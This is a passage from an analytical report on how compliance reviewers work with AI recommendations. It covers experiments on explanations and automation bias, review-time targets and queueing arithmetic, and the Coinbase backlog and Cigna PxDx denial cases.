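| Transaction data only | 62.0% | 59.5 | 76.6% | 79.2 |
| Data and risk score | 51.0% | 44.6 | 82.2% | 51.3 |
| With LIME explanation | 58.6% | 50.3 | 83.2% | 57.7 |
| With TreeInterpreter explanation | 56.5% | 43.0 | 80.9% | 65.6 |
| With SHAP explanation | 59.7% | 45.7 | 81.9% | 67.3 |
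| With random explanation | – | – | 82.7% | 56.3 |
| With irrelevant explanation | – | – | 81.2% | 62.2 |

In the 2021 experiment, the score made the analysts faster but reduced their accuracy to roughly chance. Explanations seemed to recover some of the loss, though the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant. With the realistic fraud rate, the score made the analysts faster and more accurate, and explanations slowed them down without improving their decisions. The sham explanations worked about as well as the real ones.

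Accuracy is not a very good measure here, because an analyst who accepted every payment in the second experiment would have been right about 85% of the time, more often than analysts were in any condition. Amarasinghe and colleagues also estimated how much of the possible revenue the retailer would lose through wrong decisions. The loss was 8.9% with the score alone and between 9.7% and 11.6% with the real explanations, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The times they report include ten extra minutes for each escalated payment. The score reduced escalations from 5.9% to 2.2% of payments, which accounts for about 22 of the 28 seconds it saved per payment.

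The analysts were nevertheless sure of more of their decisions with LIME explanations (36%) than with the score alone (24%). A firm that asked its reviewers whether they liked the explanations would get an encouraging answer but learn nothing about the quality of their decisions.

Three analysts is a very small sample, and both experiments introduced the explanations last, when the analysts may have been more practised or more tired. But the analysts were professionals doing their usual job, which is rare in this research. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) examined 37 studies and found many contradictory results, which they attribute partly to vague task descriptions and too few tests with the intended users. They also report that experts rely less on explanations of individual cases because they can often decide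 from the raw data. This may be why the fraud analysts gained nothing. A new level 1 reviewer might gain more, or be easier to mislead.

### When an explanation makes checking cheaper

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking the AI against the benefit of being right. An explanation should therefore reduce blind agreement only if it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

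In one study, paid online participants had to find the right one of four exits from a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. It also highlighted its route for half of the participants. The highlighted route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, which was 50 by 50 squares, people shown the route accepted wrong exits less often, because following a coloured line is much easier than solving the maze.

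The form of the explanation mattered as well. In a second experiment, written directions such as "left, up, right" worked no better than no explanation, since participants had to trace every step of the AI's route themselves. In another version, the route turned blue wherever the AI had gone through a wall, and nobody accepted a wrong exit, although only 15 people saw this version. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one earned them 50 cents instead of one cent.

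This fits the fraud analysts' results quite well. Knowing that a shipping address raised the risk score doesn't help an analyst check whether the address is genuine. The restaurant's alert record, by contrast, shows the growth in cash deposits next to the flat card takings, so the reviewer can compare them in seconds.

In the mazes, whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the route could see the mistake. But a language model can justify a wrong recommendation about an alert without leaving any such sign, for example by stating that "cash deposits are normal for this type of business."

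### What language models have changed

Newer experiments test explanations that language models write in ordinary prose, with mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people more likely to agree with the model, whether it was right or wrong. The explanations also made people more confident and less likely to ask a follow-up question, which is a worrying combination in a reviewer.

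*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that a language model's explanations clearly helped people judge an AI's answers to questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools. With an explanation, people accepted 89.2% of the AI's correct answers and overturned 47.5% of its wrong ones, compared with 62.5% and 27.5% without one. Explanations therefore raised the catch rate, the share of wrong answers that a reviewer overturns, by 20 percentage points, but it remained below half.

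Overall accuracy was 72.5% for people who saw the AI's explanations and 48.5% for people who saw only its answers. These figures imply that the AI was right about 60% of the time, so always accepting its answer would have been more accurate than reviewing it without explanations but less accurate than reviewing it with them.

The disagreement may arise because an LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check the explanation against the text, while many factual answers give the reader nothing to check against. This would also explain why, in the 2025 research that *PaperTrail* (2026) summarises, people relied less on wrong answers when they had sources they could verify. Showing more of the model's answers is not a substitute for such sources. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), when people saw the model's top two answers,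 any improvement on the questions that the model got wrong was no larger than chance variation would explain.

None of this research involved compliance alerts, but a bank has begun using such explanations for real alerts. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at OCBC in Singapore that looks for money mules, people whose accounts criminals use to move the proceeds of fraud. A machine-learning model scores customers, a second program identifies the ten facts that most affected each score, and a language model uses these to write the analyst a short narrative.

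In the first month, three analysts confirmed 89% of the system's alerts as mules, compared with 61% under the old rules, while the number of alerts rose from 211 to 302. The analysts said the narratives saved them effort and let them judge quickly whether an alert was plausible. Early versions showed the scores with charts, and the bank added the narratives later. However, the published comparison is between the complete system and the old rules, so the better results may come entirely from the scores. The 89% also depends on the analysts' own decisions, so it would rise if a persuasive narrative led them to confirm an innocent customer as a mule.

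Zhang and colleagues report no catch rate. They had evaluators rate narratives written by three language models, but only for 20 alerts about confirmed money mules, so the ratings can't show how the models would describe an innocent customer. The model they chose scored 4.2 out of 5 for factual accuracy and 2.9 for completeness. They asked it for suspicious patterns and red flags but not for an innocent explanation.

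One of the two published narratives shows the effect of this. It says the customer "has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and suggests that somebody may be using established accounts for crime. The 32 years may be the customer's age, since the scoring model relies heavily on the number of days since birth. The narrative then lists a recently opened account as another possible red flag. The analysts confirmed that this customer was a mule, so the alert was apparently right. But if both a long history and a new account count as suspicious, a narrative like this could fit almost anyone.

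## What review-time targets measure and what they leave out

A firm knows how long a review took as soon as the reviewer closes the alert, but it may not learn for years, if ever, whether the decision was right. Managers therefore have good reason to set time targets for review teams, such as "close 95% of alerts within 24 hours". However, a team can meet such a target by getting to alerts promptly or by giving each one very little attention, and the usual figures look the same in both cases.

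### Four different times

Suppose an alert appears at 9:00 on Monday, and a reviewer opens it at 14:00 on Wednesday and closes it at 14:06. Its waiting time is 53 hours, and its handling time, the time the reviewer spends working on it, is six minutes. Its time-to-approve is 53 hours and six minutes if the firm counts from when the alert appeared, or six minutes if it counts from when the reviewer opened it. Two firms could therefore report different figures for identical work.

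Time-to-approve indicates almost nothing about the reviewer's care if it is counted from when the alert appears. When an alert waits two days and is then reviewed in six minutes, spending 30 minutes on the review instead would raise the total by less than 1%. Counting from when the reviewer opens the alert leaves out the two-day wait.

Legal deadlines are separate from review-time targets. For an alert about a new rule, the deadline is the day the rule takes effect, regardless of when anyone opens the alert. For suspicious payments, a US bank's reporting period starts only when a reviewer finds the activity suspicious, so a bank with a large backlog of unopened alerts could in theory have no late reports.

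The New York State Department of Financial Services' *Consent Order* of January 2023 against the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase describes the reporting deadline as 30 days from "detection". It treats the months that alerts went unread as a failure to investigate and report on time.

### Hours needed and hours available

If each of the invented firm's 1,000 daily alerts takes 20 minutes, the firm needs about 333 hours of review a day. Its 40 reviewers have 6.5 working hours each, or 260 hours in total, which is enough for 780 alerts. The backlog therefore grows by 220 alerts a day and reaches 4,400 after 20 working days.

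The reviewers could also clear all 1,000 alerts by spending 15.6 minutes on each. A quota of 25 alerts per reviewer per day has the same effect without anyone openly ordering shorter reviews. The manager's report then shows no backlog, but it doesn't show that each alert received 4.4 fewer minutes of review.

A better option is to divide the time unevenly. With the severity tiers described earlier (100 high, 300 medium and 600 low), the firm could allow 60, 20 and 6 minutes:

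$$100 \times 60 + 300 \times 20 + 600 \times 6 = 15{,}600 \text{ minutes} = 260 \text{ hours}$$

This allocation uses exactly the hours available. Even at six minutes per alert, the low tier gets more review time per real case than the high tier. Reviewers spend 60 hours a day on low alerts to find at most five real cases, which is at least 12 hours per case. They spend 100 hours a day on high alerts to find 30 real cases, or a little over three hours per case.

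Quotas also make closing an alert more convenient than escalating it. If closing an alert takes 6 minutes and writing up an escalation takes 25, each escalation takes an extra 19 minutes, enough time to close three more alerts. Most reviewers would still escalate an obvious case, but the quota can influence their decisions on doubtful ones, where closing is easy to justify.

Percentage targets have a similar flaw. The firm's 50 real cases are 5% of its alerts and are likely to take the longest to review. Its reviewers could close the 950 harmless alerts within 24 hours, leave all 50 real ones until next month, and still meet a 95% target every day.

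### Why a full schedule still builds a backlog

Little's law, a basic result in queueing theory, links the size of a queue to the time spent in it. If a queue is stable over the long run, then

$$L = \lambda W$$

where *L* is the average number of open alerts, *λ* is the number that arrive per day and *W* is the average number of days an alert stays open. A firm with 1,000 new alerts a day and 3,000 open ones therefore takes three days on average to deal with an alert. A manager can work this out from two counts, without timing anything. It is also a handy check on reported figures. If the same firm claims an average time-to-approve of one hour, it must be counting from the opening.

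The other useful quantity is utilisation, the hours of work needed divided by the hours available. The 60, 20 and 6 minute plan has a utilisation of 100%, which looks efficient but works only if exactly 1,000 alerts arrive every day. On a day with 900, the reviewers run out of alerts and the spare hours are lost, because nobody can review Tuesday's alerts on Monday. On a day with 1,100, they leave 100 unreviewed. Busy days can always add to the backlog, but quiet days can only reduce it to zero:

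$$\text{backlog tonight} = \max(0,\ \text{backlog last night} + \text{arrivals} - \text{capacity})$$

Here is what this does to the invented firm if the number of alerts varies randomly around 1,000, with about two days in three falling between 900 and 1,100. (The calculation assumes a bell curve with a standard deviation of 100, and that each day is independent of the last.)

| Reviewers | Alerts they can clear per day | Utilisation | Average backlog at the end of the day |
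|---|---|---|---|
| 44 | 1,100 | 91% | about 13 |
| 42 | 1,050 | 95% | about 50 |
| 41 | 1,025 | 98% | about 150 |
| 40 | 1,000 | 100% | keeps growing: about 1,200 after 250 working days, 2,500 after 1,000 |

With two more reviewers, a backlog that would otherwise keep growing clears in about 20 minutes. Real queues are probably worse, because busy days come in runs (during a wave of fraud, for example, or after a badly chosen new threshold) and reviewers fall ill.

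A manager who doesn't understand this will see a team with exactly enough staff on paper and a growing backlog, and may conclude that the reviewers are slow. If the manager then shortens the time allowed per alert, the backlog shrinks, which seems to confirm that conclusion.

### How long it takes to read a file

Any review that involves reading takes a minimum amount of time. At an assumed ordinary reading pace of 240 words a minute, a 600-word file takes 2.5 minutes to read, before the reviewer opens a linked document, compares two figures or thinks about them. A one-minute target is too short to read the file, while a six-minute target for a low-tier alert leaves 3.5 minutes for checking.

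Experienced reviewers don't read every word. They may go straight to the table of transactions because they know it usually has enough information to decide the alert. One minute is less than the minimum reading time, so the firm can't claim that a reviewer who decided that quickly read the whole file, but the decision may still be right.

A firm can speed up reviews by shortening the file, but what it cuts matters. The checkable record of the restaurant owner's deposits in the previous section has about 130 words and takes half a minute to read. The summary that recommended closing the alert has about 25 words and takes six seconds, but it leaves out everything suspicious. A reviewer with a ten-second target would have time to read only the summary.

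Vendors advertise times well below this minimum. *The End of the Manual Alert Review Era*, from the software company Castellum.ai, claims that reviews that once took five minutes, and often 15, can now take "thirty seconds or less". At that rate, the invented firm's 1,000 daily alerts would take about eight hours to review, and two reviewers could replace 40. But a person reads about 120 words in 30 seconds, a fifth of the file. The claim can still be true if the software reads the file and the analyst only approves its conclusion, but then the 30 seconds measures approval time. The company also says that accuracy improves, but gives no data.

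Khan warns in *Managing sanctions alert fatigue and strengthening Level 1 compliance controls* that level 1 analysts who must clear hundreds of matches per shift to meet their targets start rubber-stamping them as "an informal coping mechanism". This is plausible, but he offers no data either, and he is the marketing lead of another vendor. His company uses warnings about speed to sell software similar to that of the first vendor, which promises speed.

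### Coinbase's 100,000 alerts

Coinbase recorded a backlog of alerts as cleared without properly reviewing them. The exchange had grown much faster than its compliance team. According to the New York State Department of Financial Services, its monthly transactions in November 2021 were 25 times their level in January 2020, and by the end of 2021 it had more than 100,000 unreviewed transaction-monitoring alerts, many of them months old. The invented firm, falling behind by 220 alerts a day, would take almost two years to build up a backlog that size.

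Coinbase hired more than 1,000 outside contractors to "burn through" the backlog. In April 2022 it told the Department that the backlog was gone, although its own checks had found serious problems with some of the work in March. In May it hired an audit firm to examine three contractors that had cleared about 73,000 alerts in total. The auditors took samples and reported in July that more than half of the alerts had failed the quality check. One contractor failed on 96% of a sample of 186 alerts of one type, and another failed on 73% of a sample that was also limited to one type. Coinbase decided to review about 52,000 alerts again, and did not tell the Department about the problem until July.

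Some of Coinbase's alerts concerned possible money laundering, drug trafficking and child sexual abuse material, and the company filed some suspicious activity reports more than six months after it first knew of the activity. The number and age of open alerts alone would still have suggested complete success in April. Coinbase paid a $50 million penalty and agreed to spend another $50 million on compliance.

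The order cites inadequate training and supervision as the cause and doesn't give the contractors' handling times, so it doesn't show that they worked too fast. The backlog was only about 100 alerts per contractor, so they may well have had enough time for each one, although new alerts kept arriving. A decision that failed a quality check wasn't necessarily wrong, since a reviewer can reach the right answer and document it badly. Nothing in the order indicates that AI wrote the alerts or recommended what to do with them. The case shows that clearing a queue is different from reviewing it, but it provides little evidence of how many minutes a good review needs.

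### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The shortest review times come from health insurance. The news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in 2023 that doctors at the US insurer Cigna had denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022. According to internal documents, the doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total.

The system behind this is called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis". Cigna keeps a list of tests and treatments, with the illnesses for which it considers each one necessary. Software compares each claim with the list, and the claims that don't match go to Cigna's medical directors, because many states require a doctor to review denials made on medical grounds. Former employees said the directors signed these denials in batches without opening the patients' files. "It takes all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time,"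 one former Cigna doctor said. At the average of 1.2 seconds per claim, a batch of 50 would take a minute, so some directors may have been slower.

Cigna also sent its directors monthly scorecards showing how many PxDx cases they had handled. One director rejected 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, or about 3,000 per working day. At that rate, even a director who did nothing else for 6.5 hours a day would have had less than eight seconds for each claim.

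The savings depended on speed. An ordinary denial went through a nurse and a doctor and could cost a few hundred dollars to process, so Cigna had simply paid many small claims. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million in medical costs. That is about $135 per denial, less than an ordinary review would have cost.

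Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, so it would rarely have found out about its mistakes. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had confirmed he had a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna upheld its denial, saying he had no previously documented deficiency. An outside reviewer overturned the denial seven months after the test.

Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete" and that it was incorrect to say its doctors rejected claims without examining them, but it didn't respond to detailed questions about the numbers. In a press release, Cigna (2023) called PxDx a simple process for paying doctors faster. Becker's *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report 'riddled with factual errors'* reports the company's position that PxDx covers about 50 common, low-cost services and pays correctly coded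 claims automatically, while the others go to a physician for individual review, at most 50 at a time. Cigna says on its website that a claim can be resubmitted with a different diagnosis code. InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna says 4th lawsuit still shows no evidence of improper claim denials* includes a company statement that PxDx is "not powered by AI or an algorithm" and that patients don't lose care because the review takes place after treatment.

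Some of this fits ProPublica's account well, including the batches of 50. The main disagreement is over whether a doctor who signs a batch has reviewed each claim in it. If the average of 1.2 seconds per claim is right, the doctor has time to read about five words of each.

Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) let part of the case continue. The insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and Cigna argued that its doctors met this requirement by using PxDx. The judge found that the plans' plain language did not allow an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He also wrote that doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds per request allegedly could not even oversee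 the algorithm.

The judge had to assume at this stage of the lawsuit that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so he made no findings about what Cigna did. He dismissed all six plaintiffs' claims for unpaid benefits. He also dismissed the remaining claims of three plaintiffs because Cigna's evidence showed that PxDx had not processed their requests.

In its formal answer, Cigna (2025) denied the allegation about 1.2 seconds and again denied that PxDx is an "algorithm", but admitted using PxDx to determine whether certain services were medically necessary. The *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026) mentions a second class action over PxDx in Connecticut and a November 2027 trial date in the California case. *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* (Hoff, 2026) reports that the California plaintiffs asked the court at the end of October 2026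 to let them represent 3 million people.

In insurance claim review, as in many alert queues, software recommends a decision and a professional's approval makes it official. Insurance claims differ from compliance alerts, though, and matching codes against a list is much simpler than what current AI does.

### Experiments with a time limit

Time pressure could lead reviewers to make more mistakes of their own or to rely more on the machine, including when it's wrong. Only the second effect involves automation bias, and the evidence for it is mixed.

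The most relevant recent experiment comes from medicine. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts, most with over 15 years' experience, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. Two weeks later they judged the same images with an AI's estimate shown. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest. In each round, the experts had a ten-second countdown for half of the images.

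| | No time limit | Ten seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI (percentage points) | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI (percentage points) | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Correct judgements that became wrong after bad AI advice | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (percentage points) | 19.4 | 27.8 |
| Weight given to the AI's estimate (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

A judgement counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the level that a common genetic test requires. The weight in the last row measures how far an expert moved towards the AI's estimate. An expert who first estimated 20%, saw the AI's 40% and then answered 30% would have a weight of 0.5.

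The experts gave up correct judgements at a rate of about 7% both with and without the countdown. The countdown did make them rely somewhat more on the AI, a statistically significant difference. When bad advice misled them, their final judgements were also further from the truth with the countdown, but there were 19 such cases in each condition, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

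The 7% understates the problem a little, because the 280 judgements include all those where the AI gave good advice. Across both conditions, the AI led experts to abandon 38 correct judgements and fix only 29 wrong ones, even though it reduced their average error. A compliance reviewer's decision is usually yes or no, like the 25% test, so these counts may be more useful than the average error. But the gap between 38 and 29 is small, and another group of experts might reverse it.

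The AI seems to have reduced the effect of hurry on the experts' accuracy. The countdown added 1.7 points to their average error when they worked alone and only 0.5 when they had the AI, although the difference between those increases was not statistically significant. A firm that can't give its reviewers more time might reasonably give them a good model instead. But a ten-second countdown is a crude imitation of a long queue, as Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge, and it can't show how a reviewer's attention changes after 200 alerts.

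Other studies have found mixed effects of time pressure. Rosbach and colleagues cite work by Rice and others from 2008 in which people relied more on automation under time limits, and a 2022 study by Rieger and Manzey that found the opposite. In an experiment on predicting students' performance, time limits made it harder for people to move away from an AI's suggestion. In research on how consumers judge prices, time pressure did not significantly change how strongly a first number influenced them.

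One possible explanation is that people in a hurry choose whatever is quickest. They may ignore the machine's advice and trust their first impression if they have to read and interpret it, but accept it if that takes only one click. None of these experiments tested this explanation directly, but if it is right, it would be a problem for alert queues, where approving the recommendation is nearly always the quickest option.

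Speed alone is also a poor sign of quality. The fraud analysts in the previous section worked faster with a risk score in both experiments, but they became less accurate in one and more accurate in the other.

### When a quick review is the right one

Firms still have good reasons to set time targets. In spring 2021 a fraudster opened a Coinbase account in a company's name, moved more than $150 million into it from the company's bank account in a single day, and immediately converted the money and sent it elsewhere. Coinbase found out six days later, when the bank called. Investigators did recover the money, but a careful review at that point could not have made up for the delay. Delay also hurts innocent customers, who may be unable to pay their rent while they wait for a reviewer to clear a false alarm.

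Many alerts need only a few seconds of review. In sanctions screening, where true matches are extremely rare, a customer often shares only a name with a sanctioned person. If the sanctioned person is a man born in 1951 and the customer is a woman born in 1998, a reviewer can close the alert almost at once, and five more minutes would add nothing. A minimum review time for every alert would take time away from the cases that need it. Without any target, though, low-priority alerts might never be reviewed, because more urgent ones keep arriving.

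These are mostly arguments for limiting the waiting time. If the alert that waited from Monday to Wednesday had concerned a fraudulent transfer, halving its waiting time would have saved more than a day, compared with three minutes for halving its handling time. Shorter reviews reduce the wait by freeing reviewers for the next alert, but so does a bigger team or a filter that raises fewer false alerts. A time-to-approve target doesn't distinguish between these methods, and shortening reviews is usually the cheapest.

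## Alert fatigue and automation bias in experiments and at work

Reviewers can get alerts wrong even with enough time. Those with alert fatigue trust the software too little and dismiss true alerts. Automation bias has the opposite effect, leading reviewers to accept wrong recommendations. So if a manager tells a tired team to take alerts more seriously, the team may start escalating whatever the software suggests.

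Alert fatigue and automation bias used to come from different systems. Filters that raised too many alerts caused fatigue, while autopilots and diagnostic software that gave confident advice caused automation bias. An AI that raises alerts and also proposes closing them can cause both problems in the same queue.

### Where the two failures meet

Suppose the invented firm buys an AI that recommends closing or escalating each of its 1,000 daily alerts, with these results:

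| | Deserve action | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI recommends escalating | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| AI recommends closing | 10 | 930 | 940 |

The AI is right about 970 alerts, which is better than most of the systems described so far. It still recommends 20 needless escalations and 10 wrong closures a day.

Alert fatigue and automation bias cause opposite errors on the 60 alerts that the AI recommends escalating. A reviewer with alert fatigue dismisses some of the 40 real cases because nearly everything else that day was harmless, while a reviewer with automation bias escalates all 60, including the 20 harmless ones. A manager can therefore get some idea of which problem the team has by looking at what happened to these alerts.

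For the other 940 alerts, alert fatigue and automation bias both lead the reviewer to close the alert. The reviewer expects a false alert, the AI recommends closing it, and closing is right 930 times. If the reviewer also closes the ten real cases, the record doesn't show whether the cause was fatigue, automation bias or an honest misjudgement. These mistakes are also more serious, because nobody is likely to look at a closed alert again.

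Psychologists divide the errors people make with automated advice into commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, and omission errors, in which a person overlooks a problem that the machine failed to point out. Rosbach and colleagues also use this distinction in their pathology study. If the AI wrongly recommends closing the restaurant owner's alert and the reviewer agrees, that is a commission error, even though the result is inaction. If the AI's summary leaves out the $20,000 transfer to the owner's new company and the reviewer never looks for such a transfer, that is an omission error.

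An omission error requires that the person could have found the problem, so the bad transactions that the firm's software never flags don't count.

### Why reviewers miss rare cases

The best-known examples of alert fatigue come from hospitals, where doctors override many of the warnings that prescribing software gives about allergies and drug interactions. But a high override rate doesn't prove fatigue, since even a perfect reviewer at the invented firm would dismiss 95% of alerts. To show fatigue, a researcher has to find dismissed warnings that deserved action, or show that the same doctor responds less to the same warning as the number of warnings grows.

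Experiments on visual search show that rarity alone can cause people to miss targets. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues reported that people searching a series of images for a target missed it more often when few of the images contained one, even though the rare targets were no harder to see than the common ones. Later tests found the same pattern in professionals, including airport screeners and radiologists.

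Boredom is the obvious explanation, but a reviewer who is wide awake can show the same pattern. Suppose each alert leaves the reviewer with an impression of how suspicious it is, a number *x*. Harmless alerts average 0 and real cases average 2, both with a standard deviation of 1, so the two groups overlap. The reviewer escalates an alert when *x* is above some cut-off. If a share *p* of the alerts deserves action, the cut-off that gives the fewest mistakes is

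$$x^* = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1-p}{p}$$

When half of the alerts deserve action, the cut-off is 1 and the reviewer misses 16% of the real cases. At the invented firm, only 5% of alerts deserve action, so the cut-off rises to about 2.5 and the same reviewer misses 68% of the real cases while reading just as carefully.

| What the reviewer tries to do | Real cases escalated, of 50 | Harmless alerts escalated, of 950 | Mistakes in total |
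|---|---|---|---|
| Close everything | 0 | 0 | 50 |
| Make as few mistakes as possible | 16 | 6 | 40 |
| Treat one missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless escalation | 42 | 151 | 159 |

The careful reviewer in the middle row gets 96% of decisions right but misses 34 of the 50 real cases. The reviewer in the bottom row makes four times as many mistakes but is far more useful to the firm, provided that a missed case really is that much worse than a needless escalation. If managers judge reviewers by their share of correct decisions, or complain whenever level 2 sends an alert back as trivial, they push the team to behave like the reviewer in the middle row, even if no one is tired.

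Reviewers are likely to miss a larger share of real alerts when an AI sorts the alerts first. Of the 940 alerts that the AI recommends closing, only ten, or about 1%, are real. A reviewer trying to make as few mistakes as possible across the 940 would miss nine of those ten. The true miss rate would probably be higher, because these ten cases looked harmless enough to mislead the AI. A more accurate AI leaves fewer errors for the reviewer to find but makes each one harder to spot.

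In American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, Patrick Hall, the chief AI officer of George Washington University's business school, says that "our brains just aren't good at finding a one-in-a-million error". He argues that people tune out when they check something every day and never find anything wrong. This is his expert opinion, not a measurement, but it agrees with the search experiments.

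A firm that can count missed cases could tell these two causes apart. Reviewers miss more real cases either way, but they make fewer needless escalations only if they have raised their cut-off, not if they have stopped reading properly.

### From cockpits to hospitals

Research on automation bias began in aviation. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) had volunteers monitor instruments in a simulated flight task, some of them with an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to report an event, people using it often missed the event, while people without it generally noticed. When the aid gave a wrong instruction, many followed it even though it contradicted other instruments they knew were completely reliable. On the monitoring task, people did better with no aid than with a very good but imperfect one.

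The comparison group makes this a test of bias. Anyone can overlook an event on a crowded panel, so the researchers needed to know how many events people would have missed anyway. Several newer experiments lack such a group, so they are harder to interpret.

Medical researchers instead adopted a measure of how often a doctor's correct judgement becomes wrong after the doctor sees the software's advice, as Goddard and colleagues recommended in their 2012 review. Rosbach and colleagues report that the studies in that review found rates of 6% to 11%, so the 7% they found among their own pathologists is typical. They also cite an estimate, from a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, that wrong advice from medical software makes an incorrect judgement 26% more likely.

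The 26% and 7% figures are compatible. If doctors working alone get 20% of cases wrong, a 26% increase raises the error rate to about 25%, or five extra mistakes per 100 cases. On these figures, bad advice misleads medical professionals fairly often, but they keep most of their correct judgements.

Part of this influence is reasonable. Rosbach and colleagues point out that a person who receives independent, well-meant advice should generally move about halfway towards it, and that people typically move only about 30% of the way. The pathologists moved about halfway, which is sensible on average, but an expert who does this can still follow the AI on the images where it is badly wrong.

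Compliance departments can't easily use the medical measure. In most alert queues the reviewer sees the recommendation first, so there is no independent judgement to compare with the final one.

### 2,784 people checking an AI's figures

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 online workers in the United States. Each participant saw ten tables of greenhouse-gas emissions from company reports. Each table had a figure above it "according to the AI", and the participant had to decide whether that figure was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures themselves, and they modelled the wrong ones on mistakes that language models had made with the same kind of table. They scored only the last seven tables, four of which had a wrong figure.

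Participants judged about two-thirds of these figures correctly. That is a modest result, since someone who rejected every figure would have scored 57% and someone who accepted every figure 43%. How many errors they caught depended heavily on the kind of error:

| What was wrong with the AI's figure | Share of participants' checks that caught it |
|---|---|
| A misspelt or invented number | 82% |
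| A number from the wrong year or the wrong category of emissions | about 77% |
| A number that broke the definitions in the instructions | 31% |

The pattern probably applies to alerts too. A reviewer can find a wrong amount by comparing the AI's text with the account statement. It takes more knowledge to notice that the amount is right but the text gets the law wrong.

However, the 31% may reflect confusion about definitions rather than blind trust in the AI. One table contained a correct figure that looked wrong to anyone who didn't know the two standard ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. Only 21% of participants handled it correctly. The other 79% overruled the AI when it was right, because they had trouble with the definitions. The same trouble may explain many of the errors they missed, but Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without the AI's figures, so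 they can't separate this explanation from blind trust.

#### Extra work for disagreeing

Half of the participants had to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to mark it as incorrect. The extra typing made people reject fewer figures. They missed more of the AI's errors, as Beck and colleagues stress in their summary, but they also wrongly changed fewer correct figures. Accuracy was slightly higher with the typing in a simple comparison (68% against 66%), but the researchers found no difference after adjusting for participants' characteristics.

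Having to type a number therefore made people need stronger evidence before they objected, as a low share of real cases does in the calculation above. Whether this does harm depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. The experiment counted both kinds equally, but in a compliance queue a missed case is usually much worse than a needless escalation. The effect in the experiment was small, but writing up an escalation takes far more effort than typing a number, so a firm that asks for a page of reasons to escalate an alert and one click to close it discourages escalation much more strongly.

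#### Money, first impressions and attitudes

Two other changes made no measurable difference. The researchers offered some participants a £0.75 bonus for finishing in the most accurate tenth, which may have been too small or too unlikely to matter. They also varied whether the AI got the first three tables all right or all wrong. They expected this first impression to last, but it had no effect on the next seven tables. This is some evidence against the simplest account of fatigue, in which people quickly learn to ignore a machine that is often wrong. However, seeing three tables is very different from receiving false alerts for months.

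Participants' general attitude to AI predicted their performance better than their age, sex or ethnicity did. Those who had been more sceptical in a survey at least a week earlier missed fewer errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct figures. Fewer than half of the participants had taken the survey, and sceptics may differ from enthusiasts in other ways.

A firm should hesitate before recruiting sceptics because of this result. More than half of the scored figures were wrong, so suspicion helped, but the invented firm's AI gets 3% of alerts wrong. If its reviewers rejected a random tenth of the AI's recommendations to close, they would escalate 94 alerts to catch one real case.

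### Professionals who ignored good advice

The clearest evidence that people can trust a machine too little comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the study, 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to.

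The applicants were real people who had earlier spent five minutes adding up numbers and had decided how much of an invested loan to pay back. Professionals earned more money if they hired someone good at sums or lent to someone who repaid. About a third of them chose without AI. Another third had a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told AI users which kind they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

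Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion (a reluctance to take a machine's advice) rather than automation bias.

The advice still changed whom the professionals chose. Without AI advice, they somewhat favoured women. The fair AI removed that preference, while the generic AI turned it into a preference for men and also led them to discriminate against Italians. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory one.

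People can ignore most of an AI's advice and still end up with its prejudices, because their own reasons for overriding it vary from case to case and partly cancel out, while the AI's influence is in the same direction every time. Suppose that professionals choose between a man and a woman for each of 10,000 jobs, and that they pick the woman 52% of the time when working alone and 48% of the time with the AI. The AI has changed a small share of the decisions, but 400 fewer women get a job. In a compliance team, an AI that tends to recommend closing alerts about long-standing customers could skew decisions in the same way, even if the reviewers overrule it every day and regard themselves as independent.

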